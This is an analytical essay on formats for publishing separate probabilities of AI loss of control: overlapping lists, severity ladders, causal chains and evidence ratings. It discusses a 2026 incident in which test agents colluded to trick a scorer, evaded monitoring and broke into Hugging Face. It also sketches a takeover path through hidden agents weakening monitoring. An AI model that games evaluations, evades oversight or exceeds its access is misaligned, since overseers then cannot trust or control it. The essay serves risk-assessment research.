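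Takeover would be the end of a sequence, like a large release from a reactor. In principle, assessors could draw every path to it, including those in which people hand over power and can't get it back. But event trees work best when failures aren't planned. The NRC lists sabotage among the risks that its method can't measure well, and an AI system searching for gaps in its controls would be more like a saboteur than a faulty valve. If developers strengthened one safeguard, the system might try another route, so the probabilities on one branch would depend on which safeguards developers had strengthened on the others.

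According to the IAEA, reactor models also usually assume that past events don't affect the chance of the next one. That assumption is reasonable for lightning strikes, but not for AI incidents that lead companies to add safeguards. NUREG-1150 describes its plants as they were in about March 1988, and much of it stayed useful for years because reactors change slowly. AI developers can replace a model within months, so a careful assessment could be out of date before it's published.

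Over-reliance is the worst fit for an event tree, because it usually has no initiating event. A hospital, for example, becomes dependent on software gradually. But nuclear engineers do have a way to include lasting conditions. A reactor's risks differ between full power and refuelling, so they estimate the accident frequency in each *operating state* and weight it by the share of the year the reactor spends in that state.

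Suppose a hospital's diagnostic software fails once every five years on average. For 75% of the time, the doctors on duty can manage without it, and a failure seriously harms patients in 1% of cases. For the other 25%, mostly at night, the staff depend on the software, and the figure is 30%. The expected frequency of serious harm is

0.2 × (75% × 1% + 25% × 30%) = 0.0165 a year,

or about once in 60 years. If the staff depended on the software at all hours, it would be 0.2 × 30% = 0.06 a year, or about once in 17 years.

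This calculation shows how much over-reliance adds to the harm from a software failure, but not how likely the hospital is to become over-reliant, so assessors have to supply the 25% themselves. If the software never failed, the calculation would show no harm, even if every doctor had forgotten how to work without it. For a reactor, the shares come from operating records, and a refuelling shutdown ends after a few weeks. But a hospital's dependence could keep growing for years, so assessors would need a separate forecast of that dependence before they could use an event tree.

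## In what forms could separate likelihoods be published?

Assessors could publish experts' probabilities as an overlapping list, a set of shares that add up to 100%, a ladder of severity or a chain of causes. The expert in the earlier worked example put the probability by 2040 at 4% for takeover, 30% for active evasion, 25% for oversight erosion and 40% for over-reliance. These numbers look quite different in each format.

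### An overlapping list

The simplest option is to publish the full probability of each notion, along with a warning not to add them, the most important conditional probabilities, and a range for the chance of at least one. For the worked example, an assessment might print:

> The chance by 2040 is 4% for takeover, 30% for active evasion, 25% for oversight erosion and 40% for over-reliance. These figures can't simply be added, because several events can happen together. Every takeover also counts as active evasion. Oversight erosion has a 50% chance if there is over-reliance and about 8% if there is not. The chance of at least one of the four is between 45% and 75%.

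For this, experts need only give four probabilities and one conditional probability, and agree that takeover always involves evasion. With more joint probabilities, assessors could replace the range with a single figure, which was 58% in the example.

American health statisticians already publish figures on drug deaths in much this way. *Drugs Most Frequently Involved in Drug Overdose Deaths* (Garnett, Cisewski and Ahmad, 2026) reports that 68.9% of the 106,352 US overdose deaths in 2023 involved fentanyl, 32.1% involved methamphetamine and 29.8% involved cocaine. These figures add up to 130.8% because a death that involved two drugs counts under both. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that its provisional counts "do not form discrete, mutually exclusive categories".

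Garnett and colleagues also report which drugs occur together. Among deaths that involved xylazine (a veterinary sedative) and at least one other drug, up to 99% involved fentanyl. But at most about 8% of fentanyl deaths in 2023 could have involved xylazine, since xylazine was involved in 6,096 deaths that year and fentanyl in 73,297. An AI assessment should likewise give its most important conditional probabilities in both directions. In the worked example, all takeovers involve active evasion, but only about 13% of futures with active evasion involve takeover.

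In the drug statistics, every death has its own certificate, so statisticians know the total number of deaths however much the categories overlap, whereas AI assessors have to estimate their total.

Readers can't add any of the probabilities in the list, but they can multiply a probability by the matching conditional probability to get the chance that both events happen. The main danger is that people will ignore the warning against adding and announce a 99% chance of losing control. They may also quote only one end of the range, as a press office did with the 16% minimum from the climate survey.

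### Shares by the most serious event

Assessors could avoid the adding problem by counting each possible future only once, under the most serious thing that happens in it. They would first have to rank the four notions by seriousness. The table ranks takeover as most serious, followed by active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance. It uses the fuller set of joint probabilities from the worked example.

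| Most serious thing that happens by 2040 | Share of futures | Full probability of that notion |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 4% | 4% |
| Active evasion without takeover | 26% | 30% |
| Oversight erosion without takeover or evasion | 13% | 25% |
| Over-reliance alone | 15% | 40% |
| None of the four | 42% | |

The shares don't overlap and cover every outcome, so they add up to 100% and readers can add any of them together. The first four add up to 58%, the chance that at least one kind of loss of control occurs. Experts need to supply only four shares, because the fifth is whatever remains.

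But over-reliance now appears as 15%, although its full probability is 40%. The other 25 points are counted in the rows above, because in those futures something more serious also happens. A health minister who saw only the shares might conclude that over-reliance was less likely than active evasion, when the expert thinks the opposite.

The ranking also affects the figures, even if the expert's beliefs stay the same. If assessors ranked over-reliance as more serious than oversight erosion, the share for over-reliance would rise from 15% to 26%, and the share for oversight erosion would fall from 13% to 2%.

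Comparisons over time can mislead too. Suppose that next year the expert expects active evasion in a third of the futures that previously had only over-reliance. The share for over-reliance would fall from 15% to 10%, which might look like an improvement. But the total probability of over-reliance, with or without other kinds of loss of control, would still be 40%.

American police forces used a similar method for decades. Under the Hierarchy Rule, a force reported only the most serious offence in most incidents, so if someone robbed and then murdered a victim, the force reported only the murder. The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) shows that counting every offence raised larceny figures by 3.5% and motor vehicle theft figures by 4.5%, but left the number of murders unchanged because murder ranked highest.

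These effects were small because only 11.6% of incidents involved more than one offence. In the worked example, the ranking leaves out much more, because at least 28 of the 58 points for loss of control come from futures that fit more than one notion of it.

The FBI stopped using the rule for its national data collection in 2021 because it wanted a fuller account of crime. Some police officials had feared that the new system would make crime appear to rise. If an AI assessment switched from shares to full probabilities, the likelihood of over-reliance would similarly seem to jump from 15% to 40%. Publishing both columns from the start would prevent this, although readers would need to know which column they could add up.

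### A ladder of severity

An assessment could define several levels of severity, instead of kinds of loss of control, and give the probability that things will get at least as bad as each level.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose three grades that could form such a ladder:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that deleted a live database after a user had told it not to change anything.
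- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports struggle to operate until people take the affected systems offline.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The grade depends on *severity* and *persistence*. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, including any further damage by the AI system and any harmful process it has already started. For example, if an AI system released a virus, switching off the system would not end the epidemic.

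To develop these grades, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict, and all four strict scenarios ended in human extinction. Because none was a deviation, they concluded that "loss of control" should not normally include deviations.

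The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion. The researchers adjusted for inflation a figure from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. The same assessment set the threshold at only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so the boundary could reasonably have been much lower. The upper boundary is *existential catastrophe*, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

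The bounded grade therefore covers everything from a $2 billion accident to a disaster just short of existential catastrophe. A useful scale would need at least one more grade within that range. Stix and colleagues don't estimate any likelihoods, so the figures in this table are invented.

| By 2040, an AI system causes an event at least this bad | Probability |
|---|---|
| Deviation | 99% |
| Bounded loss of control, costing at least $1.4 billion | 20% |
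| Bounded loss of control, costing at least $1 trillion | 6% |
| Strict loss of control | 1% |

Each probability includes all the rows below it, so the probabilities never rise down the table. Adding them would count the worst futures four times. Subtracting a row from the one above it gives the probability of the range between them, such as a 14% chance that the worst event will cost at least $1.4 billion but less than $1 trillion.

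Experts have to supply only one probability for each step and don't need to know how different kinds of loss of control overlap. Assessors still have to explain what counts as one event, such as whether ten separate $200 million accidents count as a single $2 billion loss.

If experts can't justify exact percentages, they could choose from wide bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends this for both likelihood and severity when there is little past data, with bands that might each span a factor of ten. Such bands can hide large differences, though, as 20% and 99% in the table would both fall into the 10% to 100% band.

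The ladder's main weakness is that it doesn't show causes. The 20% could come mostly from banks that can't function when their AI software fails, or mostly from agents that evade their monitors. Stix and colleagues grouped scenarios by outcome because most had several causes that were nearly impossible to separate consistently.

How a government should respond to a loss of control depends on its cause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, which can result from overdependence or from AI systems interacting too fast for people to oversee. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading in a stock market crash. Adversarial incidents require measures that officials can escalate, because the AI system may adapt or leave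 dormant copies of itself on other devices.

An assessment could publish a separate ladder for each cause, but an incident with both causes would appear on both ladders, and readers would again be tempted to add overlapping figures. The ladder also does not show speed, so a sudden takeover and the gradual build-up of weaknesses that Barrett and colleagues describe would be on the same step if they did equal damage.

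Using money to measure both severity and persistence can also put scenarios in the wrong category. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, because few scenarios describe persistence in enough detail to estimate its cost separately. They consider the two roughly equivalent for their 12 scenarios, but this need not hold for others. Suppose trading agents lose $200 billion in an afternoon before an exchange switches them off, while another AI system spreads to computers around the world and nobody can ever remove it, but it does only $100 million of damage. By cost, the first is bounded loss of control and the second is a deviation, although people regained control only in the first.

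Slow changes are also hard to place on the ladder. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment from their study because it was too uncertain, so it is unclear where they would put a takeover that left people alive but powerless.

### A chain of causes

An assessment could also divide the path to one outcome into steps and give the probability of each step if all the earlier ones happen. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for existential catastrophe by 2070. Its argument concerns AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand how power would help them. The table calls these "advanced systems".

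| Step | Probability if all earlier steps happen | Probability of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
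| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the probabilities down to that row. Readers can therefore see where an expert expects the danger to stop, and can replace any figure they disagree with. The fifth step is close to takeover, so the chain also gives a rough estimate of the likelihood of takeover.

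Such a chain covers only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that catastrophe could happen even if some steps did not. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. The 5% is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, given the figures in the table. Carlsmith suggests adding one or two percentage points for the missing routes. The total would still exclude catastrophes in which people used AI to seize power.

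A nuclear event tree follows both answers at every branch, but this chain follows only one. Readers may wrongly assume that every future outside the chain is safe. For instance, there is a 35% chance that advanced systems won't be feasible by 2070, but hospitals could still come to rely too heavily on simpler ones.

Multiplying the estimates can also turn small errors into large ones. If all six estimates are 10% too high, the result is about 77% too high, because 1.1 to the sixth power is about 1.77. Carlsmith tried low and high values for the six steps and got results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, at least double the original figure.

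The number of steps can also affect the answer. People may hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. If an expert gave each of ten steps a 90% chance, the overall probability would be about 35%. If the right figure for each step was 97%, it should have been about 74%. People may also give later steps too low a probability because they find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened.

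Using fewer steps may not solve this, because one broad step can hide several things that all have to happen. Carlsmith's three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. The agreement is only a weak check, because Carlsmith tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Oversight erosion and over-reliance would need their own chains. More than one chain could be completed in the same future, so readers couldn't add the resulting likelihoods together.

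### Rating the evidence instead of the probability

Some researchers think the evidence is too weak to support probabilities and instead rate the evidence itself. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues took this approach with 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself.

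Some studies covered more than one property, so the researchers had 25 combinations of study and property to assess. For each combination, three of the researchers independently judged whether the study really measured the property, whether it covered all the important aspects, and whether its results would apply outside the experiment. A study with a serious flaw in any of these areas counted as "speculative". Otherwise, its rating depended on how many of the three areas were sound and whether the results were evidence for or against the property.

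Loss of control was rated "weakly plausible" overall, as were six of the eight properties. Autonomous replication was rated "speculative" because the only two studies had opposite results. Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) was rated "weakly implausible".

Uuk and colleagues stress that "weakly plausible" describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, though readers could easily mistake it for "unlikely". The evidence may even stay weak because a property is dangerous, since researchers can't responsibly let an AI system try to escape onto the real internet to make an experiment more realistic. None of the 19 studies received the top score for how well its results would apply in the real world.

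The same label can also cover very different amounts of evidence. Strategic deception and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training) were both labelled "weakly plausible", but strategic deception had seven assessments, four of which gave weak support, while goal misgeneralisation had one.

The ratings depend partly on the raters. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 individual scores, and at least two agreed on all but one. With stricter scoring, most of the properties would have been rated speculative. With more generous scoring, agency and strategic deception would have been rated "highly plausible", and situational awareness would have moved from "weakly implausible" to "weakly plausible".

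The study excludes passive loss of control, so it has no rating for over-reliance. It also does not model how the properties interact. An AI model that can both deceive people and recognise tests may be much more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. Uuk and colleagues did not combine the eight ratings into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody has a validated model of these interactions. Like the ratings in the IPCC's Reasons for Concern, their ratings can't be added up.

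Finally, the verdicts cover only AI systems available up to mid-2025, more than a year before the study appeared. They predate the OpenAI incidents of 2026, and the rating for situational awareness looks especially dated because models now detect more often that they are being tested.

Evidence ratings could accompany any of the four probability formats, much as the IPCC gives some findings both a likelihood and a confidence level.

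### The formats compared

| Format | What experts must supply | What readers may add | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping list | A probability for each notion and the main conditional probabilities | Nothing, though they can multiply a probability by the matching conditional one | Readers may add the figures anyway, or quote only one end of the range |
| Shares by the most serious event | A share for each category, using an agreed ranking | Any of the shares | Notions low in the ranking look less likely than they are |
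| Ladder of severity | The probability of reaching each level | Nothing, though they can subtract neighbouring levels | It hides causes and can miss lasting loss of control that does little damage |
| Chain of causes | The probability of each step if all earlier steps happen | Nothing, though they can multiply the steps | It leaves out other routes, and errors multiply |
| Evidence ratings | Judgements of how good the studies are and what they support | Nothing | Readers may mistake weak evidence for a low probability |

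## Should an assessment publish separate likelihoods at all?

A panel that had collected every number in the worked example could still decide not to publish them. Its members might think the numbers are meaningless, or expect readers to misuse them.

### Arguments for separate figures

Readers can interpret a broad statement of risk in different ways. In a September 2026 post that drew more than 110 million views, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed several estimates together to explain the alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Dario Amodei a 25% chance that things go "really,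 really badly". Only Hubinger's estimate specifies a time period, and Amodei's may not refer to extinction.

People use "losing control" to describe very different events. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's agents "escaped its control" when they broke into another company's systems during a test. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote about permanently losing control of a superintelligence, after which most people could die.

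Separate labels don't prevent careless reading. Axios, for example, merged two figures from the Delphi study. But anyone can correct a misquoted figure by pointing to its definition, provided the assessment gave one.

Separate figures can also show whether experts disagree about the future or only about what words mean. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting, how likely AI is to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports medians of 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters. The two kinds of forecaster were proportionally much further apart on extinction by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*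 (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives those medians as 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The comparison is rough, because different people took part in the two exercises and AI changed a great deal in between. It still suggests that the groups agree far more about serious damage than about extinction, which a single question about "AI catastrophe" would have hidden.

Agreeing on a definition often won't settle the argument. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, which suggests that most of their disagreement would remain even if they agreed on definitions.

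Governments would respond differently to each kind of loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained AI model) and building stronger safety cultures at AI companies. Neither measure would help a hospital whose doctors had forgotten how to work without software. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that if regaining control would be impossible, governments have to invest beforehand in limiting what an AI system could attack.

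A government with a limited budget has to choose between remedies, and separate likelihoods can help it do so. One could object that choosing a remedy requires knowing a problem's cause rather than its probability, since a health service can keep training its doctors whether the chance of over-reliance is 20% or 40%. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk* that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, but somebody still has to judge whether the chance is anywhere near 5%.

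A low probability can also mislead. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people would certainly divert. The chance of a collision would be close to zero, but only as long as people kept the means to divert it. Similarly, a low estimate for takeover that assumes strong safeguards would not justify cutting them.

The last argument for separate figures is that the evidence is much better for some kinds of loss of control than for others. There are no documented cases of takeover, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has documented dozens of cases in which agents at all the major AI companies clearly acted against what their developers or users intended.

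Printing all four figures in one table could hide this difference, because 4% for takeover would look as solid as 30% for active evasion. Assessors could reduce the problem with wider ranges and evidence ratings, but collecting more data on small incidents wouldn't solve it. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths from today's AI would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but would be weak evidence about future technology.

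### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. They think a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a likelihood is *induction* from past cases, which is how insurers estimate the risk of a car accident. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way is *deduction* from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates size to frequency, but there is no such theory of how technology and government will develop.

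That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero, at least 100 times lower.

Choosing the forecasters with the best records doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Reliably showing which of the two was better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. Under the first rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens also gets a score so bad that no later success can make up for it. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to choose a number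 near the top of their range.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political as well as statistical. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and they don't think a guess is good enough. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Hickman argues that probabilities show over time who makes accurate predictions about AI, and that they complement scenarios and other descriptions. Another reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. The essay's answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who want the restrictions.

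Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because people can check them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares one set of such forecasts with the results. On a test of difficult mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. For fixing software faults, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Forecasters were less accurate on professional cybersecurity tasks, which test the skill most relevant to active evasion. They expected 62%, and AI reached 82%.

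The essay doesn't discuss separate likelihoods for different kinds of loss of control, but its argument applies to some more than others. It is a strong objection to estimating the likelihood of takeover, but a much weaker one to forecasting how many code changes people will review in 2028 or how often agents will get past their monitors. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore has a reason to separate the kinds of loss of control, if only to decide which should have a number.

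### Precision, quotation and consensus

Even a sincere estimate can look more exact than it is. The title of the forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* implies that its author could tell 17.42% from 17.43%. A rounded estimate can still mean different things to different readers. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15% chance of doom as techno-optimistic. They would reserve that description for a figure about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

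It would help to give ranges and to state what each estimate depends on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 if AI progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. A single figure would have hidden this twelvefold difference. The wording of the February 2026 international report showed that vague words are no safer than numbers.

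Publishing four figures would also give campaigners more to choose from. One group could quote the 40% for over-reliance as the risk of losing control of AI, and another could quote the 4% for takeover as the same risk. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but to other people it sounds like a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

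Several members of the UN's scientific panel criticised the tone of this debate at an event in New York on 21 September, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and don't know. The journalist Maria Ressa said people had long talked about AI risk as if either killer robots were coming or nothing much mattered. Yoshua Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and warned that if one side shouts, the other can shout too.

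These remarks could support either side, though none was about separate likelihoods. Separating knowledge from extrapolation is easier for one notion of loss of control at a time. But an official number for takeover could cause the alarm that Barral and Ressa criticised. Withholding it would still not keep numbers out of the news. The UN panel's brief on loss of control gave no probability, but Hubinger's, Hinton's and Amodei's estimates were already circulating.

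Experts' time is another constraint. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys in the Forecasting Research Institute's series. An overlapping list needs five answers from each expert, and a full set of probabilities in causal order needs 11. Asking for three deadlines under two scenarios would raise these to 30 and 66, not counting written reasons. Assessors could reduce the burden by asking about one deadline and only the most important links, but the results would be less complete.

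Members of a body that has to agree on its text might all sign a statement that experts disagree but refuse to sign an estimate of 4%. If they bargained over the number, it would reflect their negotiating skill as well as their knowledge. Averaging can be just as artificial. The average of the 20% and 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration is about 10%, which neither group believed.

The panel could instead publish outside experts' answers as survey results. Its members would then have to agree only that the survey was sound. Narayanan and Kapoor would object, because they consider the combined results of researcher surveys misleading. They want every forecast to come with a clear account of the evidence and how the forecaster used it.

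### What the Hugging Face incident should have changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

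METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were helping one another to cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal data and credentials, but no sign that the attackers had altered its public models.

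The incident bears most directly on active evasion, though how much it should change the estimate depends on the threshold. Agents had been communicating without permission since mid-May, and an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the full discovery on 19 July. The case clearly counts if evasion has to last a week, but it is debatable whether it counts if evasion has to go undetected for a month. One OpenAI team noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance.

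Suppose the expert in the worked example had defined active evasion so that the incident counts. Only the futures with active evasion would then remain possible, so the expert's earlier answers already imply new figures for the other notions. Takeover, for example, happens in about 13% of those futures.

| By 2040 | Before the incident | If active evasion has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 4% | 13% |
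| Active evasion | 30% | 100% |
| Oversight erosion | 25% | 40% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 47% |
| At least one of the four | 58% | 100% |

Few experts should adopt the figures in the last column unchanged, because they also learned that people stopped these agents and that the damage was limited. Suppose the first serious case would be this mild in half of the futures that end in takeover and in 80% of the other futures with evasion. The chance of takeover would then be about 9%.

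Alexander (2026), in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, argues that a mild first case is not reassuring, since the first cloud of a hurricane may also bring only light rain. The post attributes the opposite view to the economist Tyler Cowen. Alexander would expect mild first cases to be about as common whether or not a takeover follows, which would leave the calculated figure near 13%.

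Experts who had expected such an incident had much less reason to change their minds. If the expert had originally given active evasion a 95% chance, the estimated chance of takeover would rise only from 4% to 4.2%. Published estimates from before July would have shown which experts should have been surprised.

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was surprised by the scale of the attack and the agents' cooperation. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra said that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. "Halfway" here describes distance and does not mean a 50% probability. Cotra later added an account of how the rest of the path might go. Agents could stay hidden inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and draw in newer models. They could come to control the company as it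 handed over more work, and governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same systems. This path involves evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance, so anyone estimating its likelihood would need to know how they are linked.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wrote in *Import AI 471* (2026) that the way the agents communicated and made sacrifices for one another had greatly increased his worry that people would lose a conflict with machines.

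In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) see the 2026 incidents as primarily a security problem. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that companies will have to keep improving those methods as agents become more capable. They also think the incidents support their view that dangers from AI emerge gradually, because these agents attracted attention while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at cybersecurity.

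They do not put a probability on takeover. They recommend identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and building defences against each. This favours separate treatment, though they divide the subject by type of harm rather than by the four notions.

All these writers accept that the agents evaded their controls, even Moody (2026), who objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that "rogue" makes software sound human. They disagree mostly about the conditional probability that evasion leads to something worse. The incidents could even lower that probability. *My p(doom) is 17.42%* gives developers a better chance than before of catching a dangerous superintelligence in time, because the risks now seem likelier to emerge gradually, but still puts that chance at only 30%.

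The incident provides less evidence about oversight erosion. It revealed weak oversight at one company, but erosion means decline, and a single case doesn't show whether oversight was once better. OpenAI later delayed training its most advanced models and put more computing power into monitoring, which could improve oversight. METR and Redwood could not settle the question because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

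The likelihood of over-reliance should hardly have changed, because the agents were taking a test and nobody depended on their decisions. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with AI, so defenders may come to rely on AI more, but that doesn't show they could no longer manage without it. The increase from 40% to 47% in the table comes from the expert's earlier view of how the notions are linked, not from anything learned from the incident about hospitals or tax offices.

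A combined figure would have hidden almost all of this. Under the broad definition in the table, it would have risen from 58% to 100% and stayed there, whatever happened next. Under a definition that required a permanent loss of control, it might barely have moved, and readers could have concluded that nothing important had happened. Either way, readers could not have seen that the new evidence was mainly about evasion, or that the main dispute was about what evasion leads to.

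### Middle courses

Assessors could give likelihoods for some kinds of loss of control and only an evidence rating for takeover. This would answer much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. In the worked example, the chance of at least one kind of loss of control would still be 58%, because every takeover is already counted under active evasion. But a government would probably want the likelihood of takeover more than any other figure, and some readers would take its absence to mean zero.

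An assessment could also publish a range for each school of thought, along with its reasons. This avoids averages that nobody believes, and would show whether the schools differ on every kind of loss of control or mainly on takeover. But it could exaggerate the division. The adversarial collaboration recruited people because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how many experts hold each view or one in between.

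The participants in that project also looked for questions whose answers were due by 2030 and would most change their minds. An assessment could list such questions beside each range, but they need to be narrow enough to check. Metaculus' *Will the Hugging Face incident swarm be confirmed* asks whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that the agents took copies of OpenAI's model weights. In early September, 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%.

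Assessors could also describe each notion without giving a probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. They track seven signs of loss of control, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and assign a warning level from 0 to 5. Level 1 means the signs have appeared only in research, and level 5 means controls have fundamentally failed. The institute says in its *Q&A* that it hopes this will help policymakers decide when to act.

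The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute at level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use. Yet it finds five of the seven signs across them, and the description of level 4 includes three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. That description also includes widespread incidents in real use, which may be why the institute chose the lower level. Verbal levels therefore need thresholds as carefully defined as those for probabilities. They also describe what has already happened, so a government that wanted to know how likely level 5 was by 2030 would still need an estimate.
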